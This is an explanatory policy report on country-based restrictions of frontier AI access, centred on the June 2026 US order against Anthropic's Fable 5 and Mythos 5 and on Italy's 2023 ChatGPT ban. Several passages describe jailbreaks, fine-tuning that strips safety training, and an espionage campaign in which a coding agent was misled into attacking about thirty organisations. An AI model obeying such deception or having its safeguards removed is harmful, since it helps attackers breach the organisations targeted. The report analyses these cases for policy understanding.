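# Restricting access to frontier AI by country and its effects on global safety

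## How countries are cut off from AI models, and why it may matter for safety

Governments and AI companies increasingly decide by country who may use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A country-based restriction is any rule that denies access because of a user's location, nationality or ownership, regardless of how they have used the model. A few firms in the United States and China make frontier models, so users almost everywhere else depend on access that a foreign company or government can withdraw.

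A hospital outside the United States that uses an American frontier model to find flaws in its software could lose access overnight if the US government ordered the developer to cut off foreign users. Its security team could then go back to an older model, sign up with another American company and hope that the order does not spread, or download a Chinese model and run it on the hospital's own machines, where no government can switch it off. The Chinese model would usually have the weakest safeguards against misuse. The hospital's staff mean no harm and may barely notice the difference, but a criminal who wants to break into the hospital and lost the same American model has the same options, and will notice that the safeguards are weaker.

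Something close to this imaginary team's situation happened in June 2026, when Anthropic, an American developer, withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from all users after a US order against foreign access. British hospitals had been piloting the technology, according to a post by the member of parliament Alistair Carns that appears in CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Carns also mentioned British companies and researchers. Whether such a restriction makes people safer depends on how both the security team and the criminal respond.

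### Closed and open-weight models

Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a cloud company. Their software usually sends requests through an API, an interface to a model running on someone else's computers. Because every request passes through those computers, the developer can add safeguards at several points. It can check accounts before accepting requests, filter out dangerous requests before they reach the model, train the model to refuse them, and filter the model's answers before users see them. It can also monitor an account across many requests, since twenty questions that look harmless individually may together be preparation for an attack, and ban the account if necessary. When somebody finds a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, the developer can tighten the filters or, if that fails, withdraw the model.

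An open-weight model is one whose weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download, run and alter. Nobody can recall the weights once they are released. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, describes which safeguards still work after a model is downloaded in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Monitoring, filters and bans all require control over access, so the developer loses them for every copy that runs elsewhere. Refusal training remains because it is part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can train it out. Earlier UK AISI work, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough.

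Open weights also have benefits that closed models cannot match. A hospital can keep its data on site, adapt the model to its own systems and rely on the model not changing. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

In practice, the division between open and closed models is less clear. The largest open-weight models need a great deal of hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends 64 or more accelerator chips to run it. Many users will therefore reach such a model through a hosting company, which can check identities and keep logs if it wants to or if the law requires it. The safeguards on closed models can also fail. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing under $0.20, broke the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own customisation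 service. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators had told Anthropic's coding agent that they were doing defensive security tests, and the agent then did most of the work of attacking about thirty organisations. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Refusal training failed in that case, and Anthropic could see the campaign only because the requests ran through its own service.

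### What governments and companies can restrict

US controls have widened from chips and chipmaking tools to cloud computing and then to models, according to the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute. Each kind of rule affects different people.

The first restrictions were on chips. Since October 2022 the United States has limited exports to China of advanced semiconductors and the equipment that makes them. These controls limit how large a model Chinese companies can train and how many customers they can serve, but they don't stop a person in Shanghai from using a model running in Virginia. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chip controls alone will largely fail, partly because developers keep getting more out of less hardware, and proposes adding limits on who may query a model and at what scale.

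People can copy a model by copying its weights. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. A rule like this can stop a company from sending a closed model's weights abroad, but it can't prevent people in other countries from getting weights that are already public.

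Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on model weights would miss ordinary foreign users, because they use the model through an API and the weights never leave the developer's servers. For years American companies assumed that remote use was not an export, relying on advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The June 2026 order departed from that position, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Restrictions on use are also hard to target, because a service can usually guess a user's location from the network address but has little way of knowing the user's nationality.

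US export law also covers know-how. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. A conversation or a look at the code is enough under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*. If an Indian engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code in a San Francisco office, the law treats that as an export to India. The employer needs a licence only if sending the same material to India would require one. The rule exempts permanent residents, certain protected groups, and fundamental research of the kind scientists ordinarily publish, as BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* sets out.

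The most obvious source of restrictions is the government of the developer's country, whether that is the United States or another state. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, cites reports that China is considering tighter export controls on its own best models. Companies also restrict access themselves, through terms of service that exclude whole countries or through trusted-partner access, which limits a model to organisations that a developer or government has approved. The user's own government may restrict access too. Just Security describes proposals by US officials to limit Americans' use of Chinese models.

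Who restricts access matters because it determines which models remain available. An American order leaves a foreign hospital with Chinese models, but if the hospital's own government bans a poorly guarded foreign model, the hospital might switch to a better guarded one.

### The case for denial

The ability to find software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, so it matters who has it first. In the Financial Times' *China's own Mythos is coming*, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and former US national security official argued that Chinese models trailed American ones by about seven months in the spring of 2026, which gave American and allied organisations that long to fix their systems. According to the fellow, Chinese developers kept the lag short by using American chips and by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The fellow argued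 that the lead could grow to 18 months or more if Washington closed off the chips, the chipmaking machines, the cloud services and the models themselves, giving defenders time to secure more banks, hospitals and power grids.

Measurements by UK AISI give some support to the idea of a window. The institute describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with the better systems to prepare. On cyber tasks, it put that gap at 4 to 7 months for the open-weight models it had just tested, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so on these figures the window was narrowing.

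Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives another reason to restrict access, one that does not depend on any particular attack. When rival developers are close, each has more reason to release a model before testing it properly, and governments have more reason to put off regulation. A lead of 12 to 24 months would give them time to be more careful. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wants to hold back, which is a reason to discount its forecast. The paper does give one concrete example of how a head start can help: with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

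The argument for blocking access is strongest when the target is a capable and hostile state, the block is temporary, and defenders keep access to the model. Neither the Financial Times article nor Anthropic proposes that Washington cut off hospitals in allied countries. Blocking access is also only one of several measures, and the 18-month figure does not show how much of the extra lead would come from it.

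### The case against

Opponents reply that people who are denied access to a model seldom give up on using AI. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access without offering a governed alternative, such as a monitored cloud service at a subsidised price, pushes activity out of places where it can be audited. Some users secretly turn to unapproved tools, and others move to providers outside Western regulation. Gomes writes mainly about restrictions on open-weight models, but the same could happen when users lose access to a closed model.

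Gomes's evidence is suggestive at best. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. In a separate case, US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The survey concerns employers' bans, and the smuggling case shows people evading a control to get the restricted product. Neither shows users moving from a well-guarded model to a poorly guarded one, which the argument requires.

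Country restrictions also cut off people who never posed a threat. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that attackers still have near-frontier tools through open weights and ordinary commercial accounts, so a country can end up "denied the frontier for defence while facing near-frontier capability in offence". Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the June order on similar grounds, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Safety researchers abroad lose the model they were studying. The deemed-export rule can also cut off people who work for the developer. Rozenshtein observes that a control on weights might bar some of the researchers the company needs to fix the problem.

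How much the hospital's team would lose is less certain. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that a frontier model is not needed for much defensive work, including sorting through logs and deciding which patches to install first. They call a trailing model "a floor, not parity", which seems about right.

Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI at all. Even if that is true, it may not settle whether the controls are worthwhile. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that controls slow the spread even if they eventually fail. A delay of some months harms the hospital, but it is also what advocates of denying access hope to impose on an attacker.

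### A simple test for misuse

Part of this disagreement is about quantities, and a short calculation helps to separate them. It covers only people who would try to do harm with the restricted model. Before the restriction, the model's safeguards blocked a share B of their attempts. Once the restriction is in force, a share s of the attempts moves to a substitute, and the rest lapse. The substitute blocks a share b of the attempts that reach it. Those that get through succeed at c times the rate of unblocked attempts on the restricted model, so c = 1 means the substitute is equally capable and c = 0.5 means these attempts succeed half as often.

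With access, successful misuse is proportional to 1 − B. Under the restriction it is proportional to s(1 − b)c. Restriction therefore lowers misuse only if

s(1 − b)c < 1 − B.

This example uses invented numbers. There are 100 harmful attempts, and for simplicity every attempt that gets past the restricted model's safeguards succeeds. Let s = 0.6, b = 0.1 and c = 0.5. Sixty attempts move to the substitute, which blocks 6 of them, and half of the remaining 54 succeed, which makes 27. If the restricted model had blocked 90% of attempts, the restriction raises successes from 10 to 27. If it had blocked 50%, successes fall from 50 to 27. The restriction breaks even if the model had blocked 73% of attempts (B = 0.73). The table adds two variations, also invented.

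| Case | s | b | c | B | Successes with access | Successes under restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted model well guarded | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 | 27 |
| Restricted model poorly guarded | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 27 |
| Well guarded, but few attackers switch | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| Poorly guarded, but the substitute has caught up | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50 | 54 |

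The better a developer guards its model against misuse, the harder it is to justify cutting people off from it on those grounds. A newly discovered jailbreak lowers B, which makes a restriction easier to justify, and the dispute over the June order was largely about how far B had fallen. The last row shows that a restriction that helps in its first months can do harm once substitutes improve.

Estimates of c depend heavily on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a joint British and American test in July 2026, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe type of exploit on any of 41 flaws in a browser engine, while the best closed models achieved it on about 20 on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, which makes this the right comparison for c, and c was close to zero on that task. For the ability at issue in June, the security leaders wrote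 in their letter that Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7 were on a level with the restricted model, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). If they were right, c was near 1 for that ability. The share s is harder to estimate than c because attackers do not publish their reasons for choosing a model.

### What the test leaves out

Some attackers will regain access to the restricted model through false accounts or servers in a permitted country. If 20 of the 40 lapsed attempts in the example were made this way, there would be 2 more successes if B = 0.9 and 10 more if B = 0.5. The test also counts every success equally, although one attack on a power grid may do more damage than a thousand fraudulent emails.

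The calculation leaves out lost defence. In the favourable case above, the restriction prevents 23 successful attacks. If hospitals and others abroad left flaws unpatched because they lacked the model, and 24 more attacks succeeded as a result, the restriction would have done net harm, even if none of those attackers had used AI. Lost research has a slower effect. Outside researchers find jailbreaks that developers then close, so excluding those researchers may leave B lower next year than it would have been.

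Restricting access could help or harm safety in the long run. It leaves less material for distillation, which may hold back developers who put little work into safeguards. But Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that unilateral control could lead allies to reduce their dependence on American AI over time. Few of them can afford to train their own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski found that most countries that try to build national systems adapt open-weight models instead. The leading suppliers of those models are currently Chinese.

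## The June 2026 US order against foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order barring foreign nationals everywhere from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The United States had previously used export controls to limit who could buy AI chips, but never to limit who could use a running AI model. The order stayed in force for 18 days, and no court ruled on whether the department had the power to issue it.

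### Launch and shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version, with classifiers (smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange) to redirect requests that looked like risky cybersecurity work to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the programme in early June.

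The US government knew about the launch in advance. It and UK AISI had both helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards in testing, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who told Reuters that the government had also approved the release. That claim rests on one unnamed source with an interest in the dispute. But an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

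At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company would need an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches. The regulations do not treat lawful permanent residents as foreign, so a green-card holder in Texas could in principle have kept using the models. Organisations incorporated abroad, such as a British hospital, counted as foreign regardless of the user's nationality, and so did Anthropic's own staff on work visas.

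Within hours Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Its other models, among them Opus 4.8, stayed available worldwide.

### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic chose to comply by shutting both models down for everyone. The company said that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

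*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes another difficulty. Many requests reach a model through other companies' software, such as coding tools, sales platforms or automated agents, and some of that software switches to the newest model automatically. Suppose a bank in Chicago sends all its programmers' requests through one company account. Anthropic can tell that a request came from the bank, but not that it came from a contractor in Poland and so needed a licence. Given a few weeks, the bank could have worked out which of its staff the order covered, but Anthropic had only an evening to comply and faced criminal penalties for mistakes.

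### How the order ended

Talks began almost immediately. Anthropic's technical staff met officials nearly every day, and co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick in person. On Friday 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners". The exemption covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Because the government now approved whole organisations, nobody had to sort their staff by nationality. More than 100 companies and institutions qualified, according to an unnamed source cited by Reuters in the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

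Fable 5 remained unavailable, so Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards. This makes sense because the US government could choose Mythos 5's users from a list, but had to rely on the safeguards for Fable 5.

Press reports differ by a day on when the order ended because Commerce lifted the controls on Tuesday 30 June and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on Wednesday 1 July. Both dates come from Anthropic's announcement. Lutnick's letter of 30 June, quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), confirms the first date. He wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model.

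The letter was conditional on Anthropic's agreement to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic did not meet these conditions or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

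Foreign users did not regain access to Mythos 5 as soon as the US stopped requiring a licence for it. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored the model only to a set of US organisations and said it was still coordinating with the government about the other Glasswing partners, both domestic and international.

### The government's reasons

In public, the administration first justified the order by citing a jailbreak of Fable 5. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on 13 June that the government had received a warning that the model's safeguards could fail. Officials passed the warning on to Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the risk minor and refused to fix it, according to Sacks. Albergotti (2026) reports this in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Sacks said the jailbreak could be used to produce a working cyber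 weapon, and presented the order as a reluctant last resort.

The warning came from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon researchers had written the report. Several outlets reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had spoken to the administration about it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would not confirm this to Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body.

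Lutnick's letter instead emphasized the fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Mayer Brown criticizes the order's reach but accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give this fear some basis in the public record. The fear also explains a ban by nationality better than the jailbreak does, since a jailbreak works for American criminals too and barring foreigners leaves part of that problem in place. Export law, the tool Commerce had available, only reaches foreigners in any case.

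The most serious and least supported allegation is that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti reported this from one unnamed person familiar with the matter, without identifying the group or explaining how it gained access. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. If the report is right, the failure was in trusted-partner access, since Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected organisations from the start.

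Two other explanations circulated. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, mentions in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission, but he gives no source. Others saw the order as retaliation. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, but Sacks denied any connection between the order and the earlier dispute. Neither side has published enough to settle the motive, and the order could reflect both a security concern and a grudge.

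### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic disputed how much the jailbreak helped an attacker. In its first statement, it said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. In a fuller account on 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

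Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher with a similar view, who had seen the Amazon findings and said Amazon's staff had asked what "normal defenders would ask AI". Anthropic adds that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the dispute and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI's finding would be awkward for the government, but Anthropic is the only public source for it.

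In terms of the misuse test described earlier, Anthropic argued that B, the share of harmful attempts its safeguards blocked, had hardly fallen, and that substitutes were as good as Fable 5 for the ability in question (c = 1). If so, the order denied attackers almost none of that ability. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, with a great deal of money at stake, and the comparison covered only what the Amazon researchers had extracted. It does not show what a more determined group might have extracted from Fable 5 by building on the technique. Anthropic's answer is that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a range of dangerous abilities, though it expects that someone eventually will.

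Under pressure, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. It is unclear whether the export order was needed to bring about this change, because Sacks and Anthropic disagree about the conversation before 12 June.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, identifies an underlying disagreement over whether to restrict a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do, or whenever it has a dangerous ability, even if other models on the market have it too. Anthropic's defence works only under the first principle. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the second, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, and proof that a model offers something new may arrive too late.

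That worry applies most to open weights. Anthropic withdrew a closed model in an evening, which is fairly good evidence that access to it is reversible. But users keep the answers they have already received, including working exploits, and a rival keeps any large collection of outputs it has gathered for distillation. Acting before the evidence is complete therefore seems easier to justify for distillation than for a narrow jailbreak that the developer can patch.

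Anthropic's own statements had also made the government's position easier to hold. Throughout the spring, the company had told the public that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said a company that describes its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that governments should be able to block unsafe models. In June, Anthropic objected to the process, saying that it had received only verbal evidence and that no statute set out how such a decision should be made or challenged.

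### The legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use something. Most controls apply to items on public lists. Neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 was on a list, partly because the administration had abandoned the 2025 rule that would have listed model weights.

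Lutnick used a faster instrument, an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS tells a single company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Kessler told Congress that the letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that this one had not gone through interagency review.

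One of the two provisions the letter rested on, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. But Lutnick applied it to every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. One could defend this by saying that anyone with an account can pass the answers on, but Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using the provision so broadly.

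The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Commerce had first gone through the interagency and public notice process, which they read the same section as requiring. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the ability that worried officials.

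Even if both provisions apply, they restrict only exports, and it is doubtful that using a model counts as one. BIS's advisory opinions did not treat remote use as an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. BIS's *Advisory Opinions* lists one from November 2014 on "cloud-based storefronts". In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote use. There would be little need for the act if BIS already had that authority, so the House seems to have read the law the same way.

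Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* addresses access by foreigners inside the United States. The deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. A person who queries Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

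Commerce's best response may be to point to distillation, in which a rival rebuilds much of a model from its answers. If that is possible, access to the answers is in effect access to the model, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay counters with an analogy to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Programmers can sometimes work back from object code to the source code, yet the regulations leave object code out of the deemed-export rule. If that laborious reconstruction does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chat session one.

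Rozenshtein also suggested that the models' answers could themselves be the controlled technology. An answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify, and the user clearly receives it. This argument is cleverer than the one about distillation, but Lutnick named the models in his letter and did not mention particular kinds of answer. Under this argument, a ban on all use would also depend on whether Anthropic's filters stop the dangerous answers, which is already in dispute.

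Other statutes might not have supported the order any better. The Treasury already bars certain cloud services to Russia under its sanctions powers, but the emergency powers act behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter, calls it novel and uncertain. The order's legal basis was probably strongest for foreign employees who handle the weights at Anthropic and weakest for ordinary users, who made up nearly everyone it affected.

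### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington, DC, asking the judge to vacate the order and signalling that it would also seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also claimed the protection for informational materials.

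Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, says in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the suit raised the question of whether an agency can switch off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process. The dismissal leaves that question open for a future lawsuit. Anthropic had more at stake than any customer, but it negotiated instead of suing.

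### Reactions abroad

The order came three days before G7 leaders met in Evian, France. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six governments were "quite annoyed and upset" at the difference in treatment. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan are all close American partners, but the order applied to their citizens just as it did to Russian citizens.

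President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to try to regain access to the models. On 17 June he met Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman and led talks on giving other countries access through approved organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for countries other than the United States, and Macron said progress was likely, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. By asking Washington for a place in the scheme, Macron conceded that the United States would decide who gets access.

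*Dependence Day?* (2026), published on 15 June by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, treats the episode as another step towards making sudden cut-offs of foreign services normal, and calls for more European autonomy. In *The Anthropic episode* (2026), Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, disagrees with the more alarmed readings. He allows that the order may have been misguided or disproportionate, but sees no deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally.

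Christakis is probably right about the order's intent, since it did not distinguish between Europe and anywhere else and also affected Americans. But a foreign hospital choosing a model to build on may care less about the intent than about the fact that the US issued the order. Froman describes the choice as between American models that could become unavailable at any time and domestic or open models, largely Chinese, that are slightly behind. Chinese and Japanese developers quickly used that risk in their advertising, as Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) describe in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*.

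### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI avoided an order by limiting the release of its own model. On 26 June, the day Commerce eased the ban on Mythos 5, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it did this at the government's request. It also says this process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It agreed because it saw this as the quickest way to a wider release.

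The wait lasted 13 days. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly on Thursday 9 July, having begun to widen the preview worldwide two days earlier, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a single unnamed source for its report that the administration had given its approval. The White House and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*.

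The government limited GPT-5.6's first users to a short approved list. This kept out nearly all foreigners, along with nearly all Americans, so the government did not need to mention nationality. OpenAI also had no order to challenge in court.

### The rules as of December 2026

No published US regulation appears to bar foreigners in general from using new American models. The licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended on 30 June, and it never applied to other developers. Sanctions and the older controls on military intelligence users remain, and companies still have their own exclusions. Anthropic, for instance, does not allow use from within China.

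The existing review of new models is voluntary. Trump established it on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, by signing Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the scheme.

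The executive order contains no rule on foreign users, and it states that nothing in its section on model releases authorises a mandatory licence for new models. Ten days later, Lutnick imposed one. This did not formally contradict the order, because his letter relied on the 2018 act and the export regulations, but it undermined the claim that the scheme was voluntary. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next company come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that developers who stay outside the scheme now know this.

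In practice, foreign access to a new American model depends on what its developer and the government agree before release. The partners they choose may include foreign organisations, but the executive order does not require it. Commerce has not published the level of ability or severity of jailbreak that would lead it to send another letter. Mayer Brown points out that it could make the threshold known to every developer by listing the technical features that concern it in an existing holding category for new technologies. Anthropic has proposed a scale for jailbreaks, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which would score how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. Kessler told Congress to expect more rules on frontier releases, but at the same hearing doubted that more regulation "equates to more national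 security".

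## Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT and the exclusion of users in China

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, so researchers had little time to study what foreign users did without the models. Two earlier blocks are better documented. Italians lost access to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for four weeks in the spring of 2023, and OpenAI has never offered it to people in China. Researchers have measured how Italian programmers responded and how much scientists in China used ChatGPT anyway. Most of the evidence on more hostile users, such as rival laboratories and spies, comes from the company they deceived.

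### The Italian order

On 30 March 2023 the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order against OpenAI. The authority ratified it on 8 April, according to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023) lists the Garante's reasons: OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, and it appeared to have no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. The other reasons were that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages; none involved hacking or national security.

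Formally, the Garante restricted only the processing of Italian users' data. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. It had less choice than Anthropic had three years later, because it could hardly run a chatbot without processing what users typed. The block depended on users' location rather than their nationality, so an Italian working in Paris could keep using ChatGPT.

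On 12 April the Garante set conditions for suspending its order against OpenAI (Garante privacy, *ChatGPT*, 2023). By the end of the month the company had to publish a clear privacy notice, ask Italian users to confirm they were adults, and let people object to the use of their data for training. It also had to correct false personal information, or erase it if correction was technically impossible. It had until 30 September to add a stronger age check. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April and said it had addressed the regulator's concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restores ChatGPT in Italy, Addresses Regulator Demands* (2023).

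The ban got results quickly because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back and the Garante had told it what to change. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, but a Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains that the court decided the case on jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had broken privacy law.

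### What happened to Italian programmers' work

The sudden ban gave economists a natural experiment. Millions of programmers store their work on GitHub, a website that records each change to a public project with the time and the user's name. Researchers could therefore compare programmers in Italy with programmers in countries that kept ChatGPT. The method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect of the ban as

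(Italy during the ban − Italy before) − (other countries during the ban − other countries before).

Comparing Italy with the other countries controls for anything that affected them all equally, such as a change to GitHub itself, but not for other events that happened only in Italy that week.

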